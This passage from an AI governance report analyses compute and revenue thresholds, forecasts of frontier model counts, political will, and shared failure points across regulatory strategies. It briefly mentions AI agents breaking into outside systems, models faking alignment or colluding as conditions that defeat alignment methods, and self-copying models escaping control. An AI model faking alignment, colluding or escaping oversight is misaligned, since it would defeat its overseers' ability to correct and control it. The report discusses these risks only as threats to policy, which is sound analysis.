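| Foreign open-weight developer with little revenue | Covered above 10^25 FLOP if it offers the model in the EU | Basic duties above 10^26 FLOP | Outside the main duties | Covered only if it spends enough on research |
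| Small firm that modifies someone else's open model | Possibly covered | Probably outside | Probably outside | Outside |
| State laboratory | Probably outside if it keeps the model to itself | Outside the main duties | Outside the main duties | Covered on paper if it spends enough |

The foreign developer may escape regulation because of its compute as well as its revenue. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below every threshold in the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that EU law lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, so the EU could still regulate such a model. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. However, California counts a parent company's revenue from any source, so a laboratory with no revenue of its own could owe the full set of duties if it belongs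 to a large internet group. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI.

A firm that modifies an existing model escapes regulation as a frontier developer because it does so little of the training. Suppose a firm removes the safeguards from an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by fine-tuning it with another 1%. California counts both amounts when deciding whether the result is a frontier model, so the modified model qualifies. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used" enough compute to meet the frontier model threshold, and this firm has used only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A court might read the definition differently, but the more natural reading excludes the firm.

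New York's original law would have closed part of this gap. According to the State Senate's bill text, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators later repealed that article and adopted definitions closer to California's, which have no separate rule for distilled models.

A government-run laboratory has a budget but usually little revenue, so the $500 million revenue test is poorly suited to it. New York also exempts accredited universities and a research consortium called Empire AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. No American statute could compel a foreign government's laboratory to comply, however broad its definitions.

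### How many models cross the thresholds

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. That count is now more than a year and a half old. The paper's median forecasts, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets, are:

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
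|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast projects the total compute available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Its intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers fitted the forecast to data from those years. The medians are probably somewhat low, since the database includes only notable models. But they could be too high for any one regulator, because some of the models will never be available in its jurisdiction.

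A simplified example shows why the last column stays flat. Suppose the largest training run of the year uses 20% of all the compute spent on training released models. Models within a factor of ten of the largest together use 90% of the total, and on average each uses 30% as much compute as the largest. That average is 6% of the total, so there are 0.9 / 0.06 = 15 such models.

If total compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, this top group still has 15 models. But a threshold fixed at the bottom of the group's old range now also covers the next group down. That group uses 9% of the compute on models a tenth as large, which adds another 15. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 more models a year, on top of all those from earlier years.

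A relative threshold would therefore keep a regulator's workload steady but, like Hooker's percentile, it would stop covering older models that are still dangerous. Developers would also find it harder to apply, because they would need to know the size of their rivals' largest training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests fixing the reference point for three months at a time. This would help, although a long run could begin under one threshold and end under another.

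None of these figures is a count of developers. The 165 models forecast for 2028 could come from ten companies or from eighty, which would make a great difference to an agency that inspects companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

### Regulating companies instead of models

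Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies based on the size of their AI work, regardless of which models they train. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this definition to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

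Part of their case is that compute thresholds already miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Whoever sets a threshold must also decide what to count, for example whether to include compute used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated work and discarded versions would let developers keep substantial parts of development from oversight. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning but does not mention repeated work or discarded versions.

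Rules for companies can also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, a foreign government stealing an algorithm, or dozens of small models working together. A company would report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, so a regulator would not have to decide when an updated model counts as new, and several small updates could not add up to a large undisclosed change.

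Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, so regulating each drug separately makes more sense.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their reply is persuasive as long as the industry stays small. SB 53 deals with the problem by counting affiliates.

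They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit that for the remaining risks "we do not have any very good answer". A spending threshold goes out of date for the same reason as a compute threshold. If the cost of reproducing a capability falls 18-fold in two years, a capability that first took $1 billion of compute will then take about $55 million, far below the threshold.

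A revenue test also leaves out money from investors. In California, a start-up that had raised $5 billion but had nothing to sell would owe only the basic duties, however advanced its models were. Anthropic's framework handles this case better, because research spending can count instead of revenue. By contrast, the June draft of the Great American AI Act added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

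### Will frontier development stay concentrated?

The main reason to expect few developers is cost. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If costs keep rising this quickly, some of today's developers will probably drop out.

But total spending has grown too, so more than one company may be able to afford the largest runs. In 2020, GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute recorded for that year's notable models, so the total was enough for at most two runs of that size. In 2024 the largest run used about 10%, so the total was enough for about ten. The share did not fall steadily, since it was about 15% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, and one company may be responsible for several large runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* still predicts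 that more developers will train at the largest scales, and cites relative newcomers such as xAI and the French company Mistral.

Open-weight models are a stronger reason for doubt. Developers in the United States, China and Europe publish them, and Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind closed models. Anyone with enough chips can therefore run or modify a model that is only slightly behind the closed ones, so a regulator might have ten developers on its list while thousands of organisations outside it hold a capable model. Many of the developers publishing these models are large companies, so the releases do not show that a small group can train a frontier model from scratch.

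New dangers will therefore probably still appear first at a few companies over the next year or two, but known ones could come from many others. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

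### Signposts

Regulators could count the independent developers whose best model is less than a year behind the frontier on tests of dangerous capabilities. They would count companies under common control as one developer, and count firms that only modify other developers' models separately. How many developers an agency can oversee depends on its staff. If an inspection takes one team six weeks, that team can inspect about eight developers a year, so growth from ten developers to forty would require several more teams or much shallower inspections.

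Finding a dangerous capability in an unregistered developer's model would be more direct evidence that the definitions were too narrow. A national laboratory already testing small models could look for one in the most capable models on public download sites, whoever made them. If it found one, lawmakers could tell which gap in the law to close by checking whether the developer had trained the model from scratch, distilled it or modified someone else's.

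A registry that stays the same while the market grows is also a warning sign. If New York had the same eight names on file in 2029 as in 2027, but three times as many companies were offering capable models, the registry would cover a smaller share of them. That could be harmless, for example if the newcomers' models were all far behind, so officials would need to compare the registry with test results before changing the law.

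### Hedges

Legislators could place duties on the businesses that developers and users depend on. A site that hosts open-weight models could check that a new model has passed certain tests before offering it for download. This would cover developers with no revenue and firms that only modify existing models. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could also check their customers. Neither measure would stop someone from sharing weights privately or running them on a few chips of their own, and hosts would need a quick procedure for the many harmless models.

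A law could also combine both kinds of threshold. The most demanding duties, such as outside audits, would apply to developers whose training runs use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Registration and incident reporting would apply to every developer above a fixed amount of compute. The number of audits would then stay stable, and the regulator would still hear from the other developers above the fixed threshold.

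Lawmakers could also define coverage by capability. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would cover a model or combination of models that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This would reach small developers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability thresholds give companies a reason not to investigate what their models can do. Letting officials designate a model after their own tests, as the EU does, reduces that problem.

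Any definition of a covered developer will need correcting, so it matters who has the power to change it. Anthropic's framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The leaked draft of the company's bill is more rigid. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft would override state frontier laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. States should at least remain free to cover developers that a federal definition misses.

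Some defences work no matter who built the model. The second part of Anthropic's framework proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". The investment would include disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which take years to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour heavy spending on resilience if dangerous capabilities spread, and expect frontier models to be among the best tools for defence. Governments would have to start paying for these defences while only a few developers could build dangerous models.

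## Will governments keep wanting to act?

Governments will correct a badly drawn definition or pay for better defences only while they still want to. Every strategy for governing AI depends on governments staying interested, but plans rarely state this assumption. It is not among the 11 most common assumptions that CSET found in five American proposals.

Political will has at least three parts: the will to pass a rule, to fund and enforce it, and to keep it when it becomes burdensome. A government can have the first without the others. For example, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some.

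A government's will to keep a rule matters more the longer the rule needs to last. If a government has a 10% chance each year of abandoning a rule, the rule has a 59% chance of lasting five years, the intended duration of the invented statute. It has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years, which would be short for a halt to superintelligence.

### Why attention fades and some reforms last

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Next they learn how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest declines, and another issue takes its place. Downs expected this pattern for problems that directly hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and are not exciting enough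 to hold attention.

Catastrophic AI risk fits the first two conditions well, although repeated incidents could keep it in the news. Data centres may hold attention longer if people blame them for higher electricity bills, because a monthly bill is a regular reminder.

Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created while attention is high often outlive it. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines why some reforms last longer than others. Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986, then gradually added new ones, because each had a group lobbying for it and few people organised to defend the simpler system. Congress also deregulated airlines in 1978, and that reform lasted. It closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines built new networks that depended on being free to choose their routes. Patashnik concludes that a reform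 is more likely to last if it changes institutions and leads people to make investments that depend on it.

Downs's account is a reason to legislate while the public is paying attention, and Patashnik's is a guide to what the law should contain.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The rule required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide and was the first to control exports of model weights. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that the rule divided countries into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier of all other countries, which could buy chips up to a limit.

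Companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. Officials were told not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

The department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, in November 2026, in the same document that introduced its remote-access rule. That document says the old rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports.

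While the department had no replacement for the Diffusion Rule, demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries where Chinese companies rented them (National Law Review, 2026). The rental business began before 2025, so abandoning the rule did not create it. But the rule would have limited each middle-tier customer to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Nobody knows how much less computing power Chinese companies would have rented if the department had enforced that limit.

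The retreat was partial. Older controls on sales to China stayed in force, and BIS, the department's export control agency, now claims that a 2023 rule already covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. A data centre operator that took the government's inaction as permission could therefore be in legal trouble.

The Diffusion Rule had few of the features Patashnik found in lasting reforms. Some AI companies supported it, but the government dropped it before anyone had to comply, so few businesses had invested in anything that depended on it. Meanwhile, companies that built data centres for Chinese customers gained a reason to oppose any replacement.

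The new rule also has a weakness. BIS has to enforce it, but BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this announcement as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

### From a voluntary accord to the midterms

After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the White House chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by an independent board committee.

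President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Its text mentions possible future laws or regulations, but Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* reports that on the day of the signing Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI.

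Five weeks later, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

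These results are weaker evidence of support for AI safety laws than they look. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and the economy, high prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). Lower electricity bills might satisfy many of these voters, even if Congress did nothing about dangerous models.

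Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from safety frameworks and incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence, but warns that divided government makes their prospects uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. Even with every Democrat, they would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

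Other issues also compete for legislators' time. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that would consider a draft bill on dangerous models, cancelled a drafting session that was due before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies can also lose the will to keep a burdensome promise. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company removed this pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

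Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not easily meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act. Anthropic's voluntary pledge therefore depended partly on political will, even though such pledges are supposed to make up for a lack of it.

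The change has a reasonable defence. A personal post by an Anthropic insider, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to admit constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points suggest that nobody should have treated the original pledge as law.

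Anthropic later became more cautious again. On 30 November it announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding legislation (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the new one. The post still accepts that something changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus. That is the best evidence for the voluntary delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

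### What changes political will

Incidents can produce rules that last for generations. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and passed it in 1938. The law required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and it remains the basis of American drug regulation. Having a draft already probably helped, since legislators did not have to start from nothing while the public was angry.

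Banking is a less encouraging example. In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law imposing stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in 2023. Experts disagree about whether the earlier rules would have saved it, but Congress had become less willing to accept their costs. Most of the 2010 law survived, so fading attention can weaken a rule without removing it.

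These are famous cases, and incidents that led to no law are easier to forget. By the end of November, the AI incidents of 2026 had led to the accord and many bills, but no federal law requiring tests of frontier models. They have also led more than two dozen House members to form a bipartisan caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures and advise Congress on its response. A group like this could preserve some expertise after public interest falls.

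Industry spending seems to matter less when an issue has the public's attention. A campaign group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1, and Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the midterms (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). The industry still lost nearly every ballot measure. This fits the economist Alex Tabarrok's view, quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, that business loses power as an issue becomes more politically prominent.

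Companies may have more influence over decisions that few voters follow. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to China. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. If Downs is right, most AI regulation will eventually be decided with similarly little public attention.

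Economic dependence works more slowly. A business group's research foundation estimates that data centre investment in Ohio will total $40 billion by 2030, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits are expected to go ahead largely as planned. As towns come to rely on the tax revenue, their officials will have more to lose from strict rules. Savers may also have more to lose, because Anthropic joined major share indexes in November and many people with index funds now own part of it.

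### Signposts

Enforcement staffing and budgets are good early signs if analysts compare them with the workload. Suppose an agency has a fixed budget of $20 million a year. An earlier forecast estimated that there would be 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, the agency's budget per model would fall by 70%, from about $830,000 to $250,000, even though no one voted to cut it.

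Waivers and delays can show that a government is losing the will to keep a rule. One postponement may have a good technical reason, as when the EU gave companies more time to prepare for its high-risk rules. A second postponement, or an order not to enforce a rule that has no replacement ready, would be much more worrying. An early test of the remote-access rule comes on 17 February 2027, when data centres already serving Chinese companies must have licences. Analysts could count how many have them and how many receive extensions.

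The number of enforcement actions that regulators bring under existing law is harder to interpret, because a low number may mean that companies are complying. Comparing it with the number of reported incidents would make it more informative. If companies reported 40 serious incidents in a year and the regulator investigated none of them, the law would be mostly unenforced.

### Hedges

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which the next president can revoke in a day. Statutes are also harder to correct, so Congress could set the basic duties in law and let an agency adjust the details. But a statute does not guarantee enforcement. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can reduce this problem by requiring the agency to act, rather than merely permitting it to, and by setting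 deadlines.

Independent funding, such as fees on large developers to pay for inspections, protects a regulator from legislators who would rather cut its budget than openly repeal its rules. It offers less protection against the regulator's own leaders. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment.

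Legislators could also follow Patashnik's approach and create groups that benefit from a rule. Mandatory audits would give auditing firms a reason to defend the requirement, and developers that had paid to comply would not want new competitors to avoid the cost. The local limits on data centres may already be having this effect. National Law Review expects owners of existing sites to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. But these groups may defend a rule after it has stopped being useful.

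Private rights to sue allow enforcement to continue when officials lose interest. Two bills in Congress would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Victims would still have to trace the harm to its source, so a right to sue works best alongside a duty to keep logs.

Rules in several jurisdictions make it less likely that one election will end all enforcement. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, which may lead to new state laws, though Congress could override them. Voters can also make a rule difficult to reverse. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). This protects the ban if officials change their minds, but the risks of AI models change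 much faster, so a ten-year rule that is equally hard to reverse could also preserve a mistake.

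## Which assumptions do several strategies share, and could they fail together?

A loss of political will would weaken every AI governance strategy at once. The strategies also share other assumptions. Adopting several strategies is much safer than adopting one only if they fail for different reasons.

Suppose a government adopts five strategies, any one of which would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

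Now suppose all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of failing. Each strategy still fails 30% of the time overall, so when the shared assumption holds, each must fail for its own reasons about 22% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). The chance that all five fail is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^5 = 10%

That is about 40 times as high, although each strategy is as reliable as before. Someone who reviewed them one at a time would not notice the increase.

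| Change to the five strategies | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Add five more that depend on the same assumption | 10% |
| Halve each strategy's own 22% chance of failing | 10% |
| Halve the shared assumption's chance of failing | 5% |
| Add one independent strategy that fails half the time | 5% |

The example is extreme because a shared failure rarely ruins every strategy completely. If the shared failure instead gave each strategy an 80% chance of failing, all five would fail about 3.4% of the time, which is still 14 times as often as if they were independent.

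### Common-cause failure in engineering

Nuclear engineers studied this problem because a reactor's backup equipment is useless if the same event disables all of it. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a US reactor safety study in 1975. In the same year K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

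λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one component, and the second covers failures from a common cause. In the example with five strategies, β is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. In this model, a common cause always disables every component.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, the root cause might be a maintenance error, and the coupling factor might be that the same staff maintain two safety valves. In AI policy, the root cause could be a flawed test, and the coupling factor could be that a regulator, an insurer and a foreign government all rely on the same laboratory.

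Engineers reduce coupling by separating components and using different designs, but different designs can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 AI models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. Two auditors who use similar AI tools may therefore provide less assurance than two independent checks would.

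### Shared failures among alignment methods

Developers also combine several alignment methods, which are techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods with seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions were:

- the method costs too much, for example in lost performance
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
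- models pretend to be aligned from early in training
- models collude with one another
- narrow training causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- judging work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training reinforces the best ones | 5 |
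| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results | 2 |
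| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three methods are cheap and fit easily into current training, but the same five conditions could defeat all of them. Adding representation engineering would leave only two conditions that could defeat every method, and adding debate too would leave only the last one on the list. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a method whose weaknesses few others share over a more reliable one with common weaknesses.

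This is a theoretical analysis, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They also contradict themselves on whether deception and collusion would defeat iterated amplification, answering no in their table and possibly in their text. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The comparison is still useful because it shows which combinations leave the same gap.

### Which strategies share which assumptions

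The next table compares governance strategies in a similar way, and its markings are the author's own analysis. "Yes" means the strategy would have to change significantly if the assumption failed. "Partly" means the strategy would weaken or only some versions would have to change. A dash means little direct effect.

| Assumption | Compute rules | Export controls | Pre-release testing | Laws for large developers | Step-by-step regulation | Liability | International agreements |
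|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI needs a lot of compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Regulators can see who uses compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Yes |
| Tests detect danger | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Progress is gradual | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Developers are few | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
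| Model weights stay secure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Companies report truthfully | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Officials are competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Political will lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Lasting will and competent officials are the most widely shared assumptions. Liability depends on them less, because victims can sue without a regulator's help.

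The assumption that model weights will stay secure comes next, since five strategies would have to change significantly if it failed. Someone who steals a model needs no large training run, faces no release test and is not on any list of large developers. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

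Some assumptions are much more likely to fail than others, so it isn't enough to count how many strategies share each one. Only four strategies are marked "yes" for the need for compute, but the compute needed for any given capability is already falling every year.

Assumptions can also depend on one another. In an appendix to their study of five American proposals, Narayanan and colleagues sort assumptions into four categories:

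- factual assumptions about the state of the world
- capacity assumptions about people's expertise and resources
- mechanism assumptions about which techniques work
- normative assumptions about what ought to happen.

The view that government should oversee frontier AI (normative) is of little practical use unless government has the resources to do it (capacity). A technique for reducing a risk is useful only if the risk is real (factual). Narayanan and colleagues recommend looking for sets of assumptions that must all hold together, but do not do this themselves. Lasting will does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. Narayanan and colleagues discuss it separately as something that affects capacity, because a government without it is unlikely to attract enough technical staff.

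### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, maps these connections in much more detail. He uses the institute's draft international agreement as his model and asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups: failures to control hardware (1–3), weakening of compute thresholds (4–7), dangerous models (8–10) and political obstacles (11–15).

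He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do great harm directly, substantially help to build such a model, or do either after being modified.

| Pathway | Can governments reverse it? | May cause | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governments cannot track existing chips | With difficulty | 8 | 4, 5, 7, 13, 14 |
| 2. Governments cannot track new chips | With difficulty | 8 | 4, 5, 7, 13, 14 |
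| 3. Operators evade chip monitoring | Yes | 8, 13 | 4 |
| 4. Distributed training improves | With difficulty | 8 | 5, 9, 13 |
| 5. Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | 8 | 4 |
| 6. New methods or more inference replace large training runs | Almost impossible | 8 | 13 |
| 7. Research restrictions fail | With difficulty | 4, 5, 6 | – |
| 8. Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | 9, 10 | 7 |
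| 9. Such a model's weights get out | Almost impossible | – | 7 |
| 10. Models that can run and copy themselves get out | Almost impossible | – | – |
| 11. Society comes to depend on AI and support it | With difficulty | – | 8, 9, 12 |
| 12. AI companies gain influence | Yes | – | 11, 13 |
| 13. States refuse international verification | Yes | 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 14. Nobody deters or punishes violations | Yes | 7 | 13 |
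| 15. Geopolitics changes, for example through war | With difficulty | 8 | 1, 2, 13, 14 |

Eight of the pathways may lead to a catastrophically dangerous model, and societal dependence makes that outcome worse. Barnett considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse because nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, and the developer might secretly keep one.

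Some problems also reinforce each other. If governments cannot track chips, they have less reason to trust an agreement, so they may refuse inspections. Without inspections, more chips go untracked.

Three of the four reversible pathways are political. A new government can accept inspections that the last one refused, but it cannot undo the discovery of an efficient algorithm. This is a good reason to act first on the problems that governments cannot reverse, even when a political obstacle attracts more attention.

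Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow AI capabilities and begin diplomacy with China. He wants them to start early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. He expects the burden of these measures to be relatively small now, but it would fall more heavily on some people than others. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would leave universities and small companies dependent on cloud providers.

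The map is based on Barnett's judgement and doesn't show how strong each link is. It matters most for strategies that monitor compute. Barnett says such monitoring may not apply directly to liability or to rules that mainly require companies to report their results.

### One chain of failures

Most of the damage in Barnett's map comes from cascading failures, in which one failure leads to the next. Engineers distinguish these from common-cause failures, in which several things fail for the same reason, but either kind can make several strategies fail.

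Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10^26 FLOP of training. The table compares threefold and tenfold efficiency gains per year. It assumes 90-day training runs, H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and priced as in 2025, and frontier training compute that grows fivefold each year.

| Two years later | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
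| Chips needed | 3,600 | 320 |
| Cost of the chips | $110 million | $10 million |
| Lag of a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute | 10 months | 7 months |
| Power use before cooling | 4.5 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |

At the faster rate, compute rules fail first, because the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer covers the capability. A law aimed at a few large developers misses more of the danger, because many more organisations can spend $10 million than $110 million. The rival catches up three months sooner, which leaves the leading country less time for safety work. Treaty inspectors have to find a site that uses less than a tenth as much power.

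Liability also becomes less effective, although it does not depend directly on compute. A developer that can only just afford $10 million of chips cannot pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages does little to deter it. The strategy table does not show this problem because it covers only direct effects.

The chain can break at several points. Large developers might keep their best methods secret, or a government might lower its threshold in time.

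### When one failure helps another strategy

One strategy's failure can also make another more likely to succeed. Rausand and Lundteigen call this negative dependence, meaning two things fail together less often than if they were independent.

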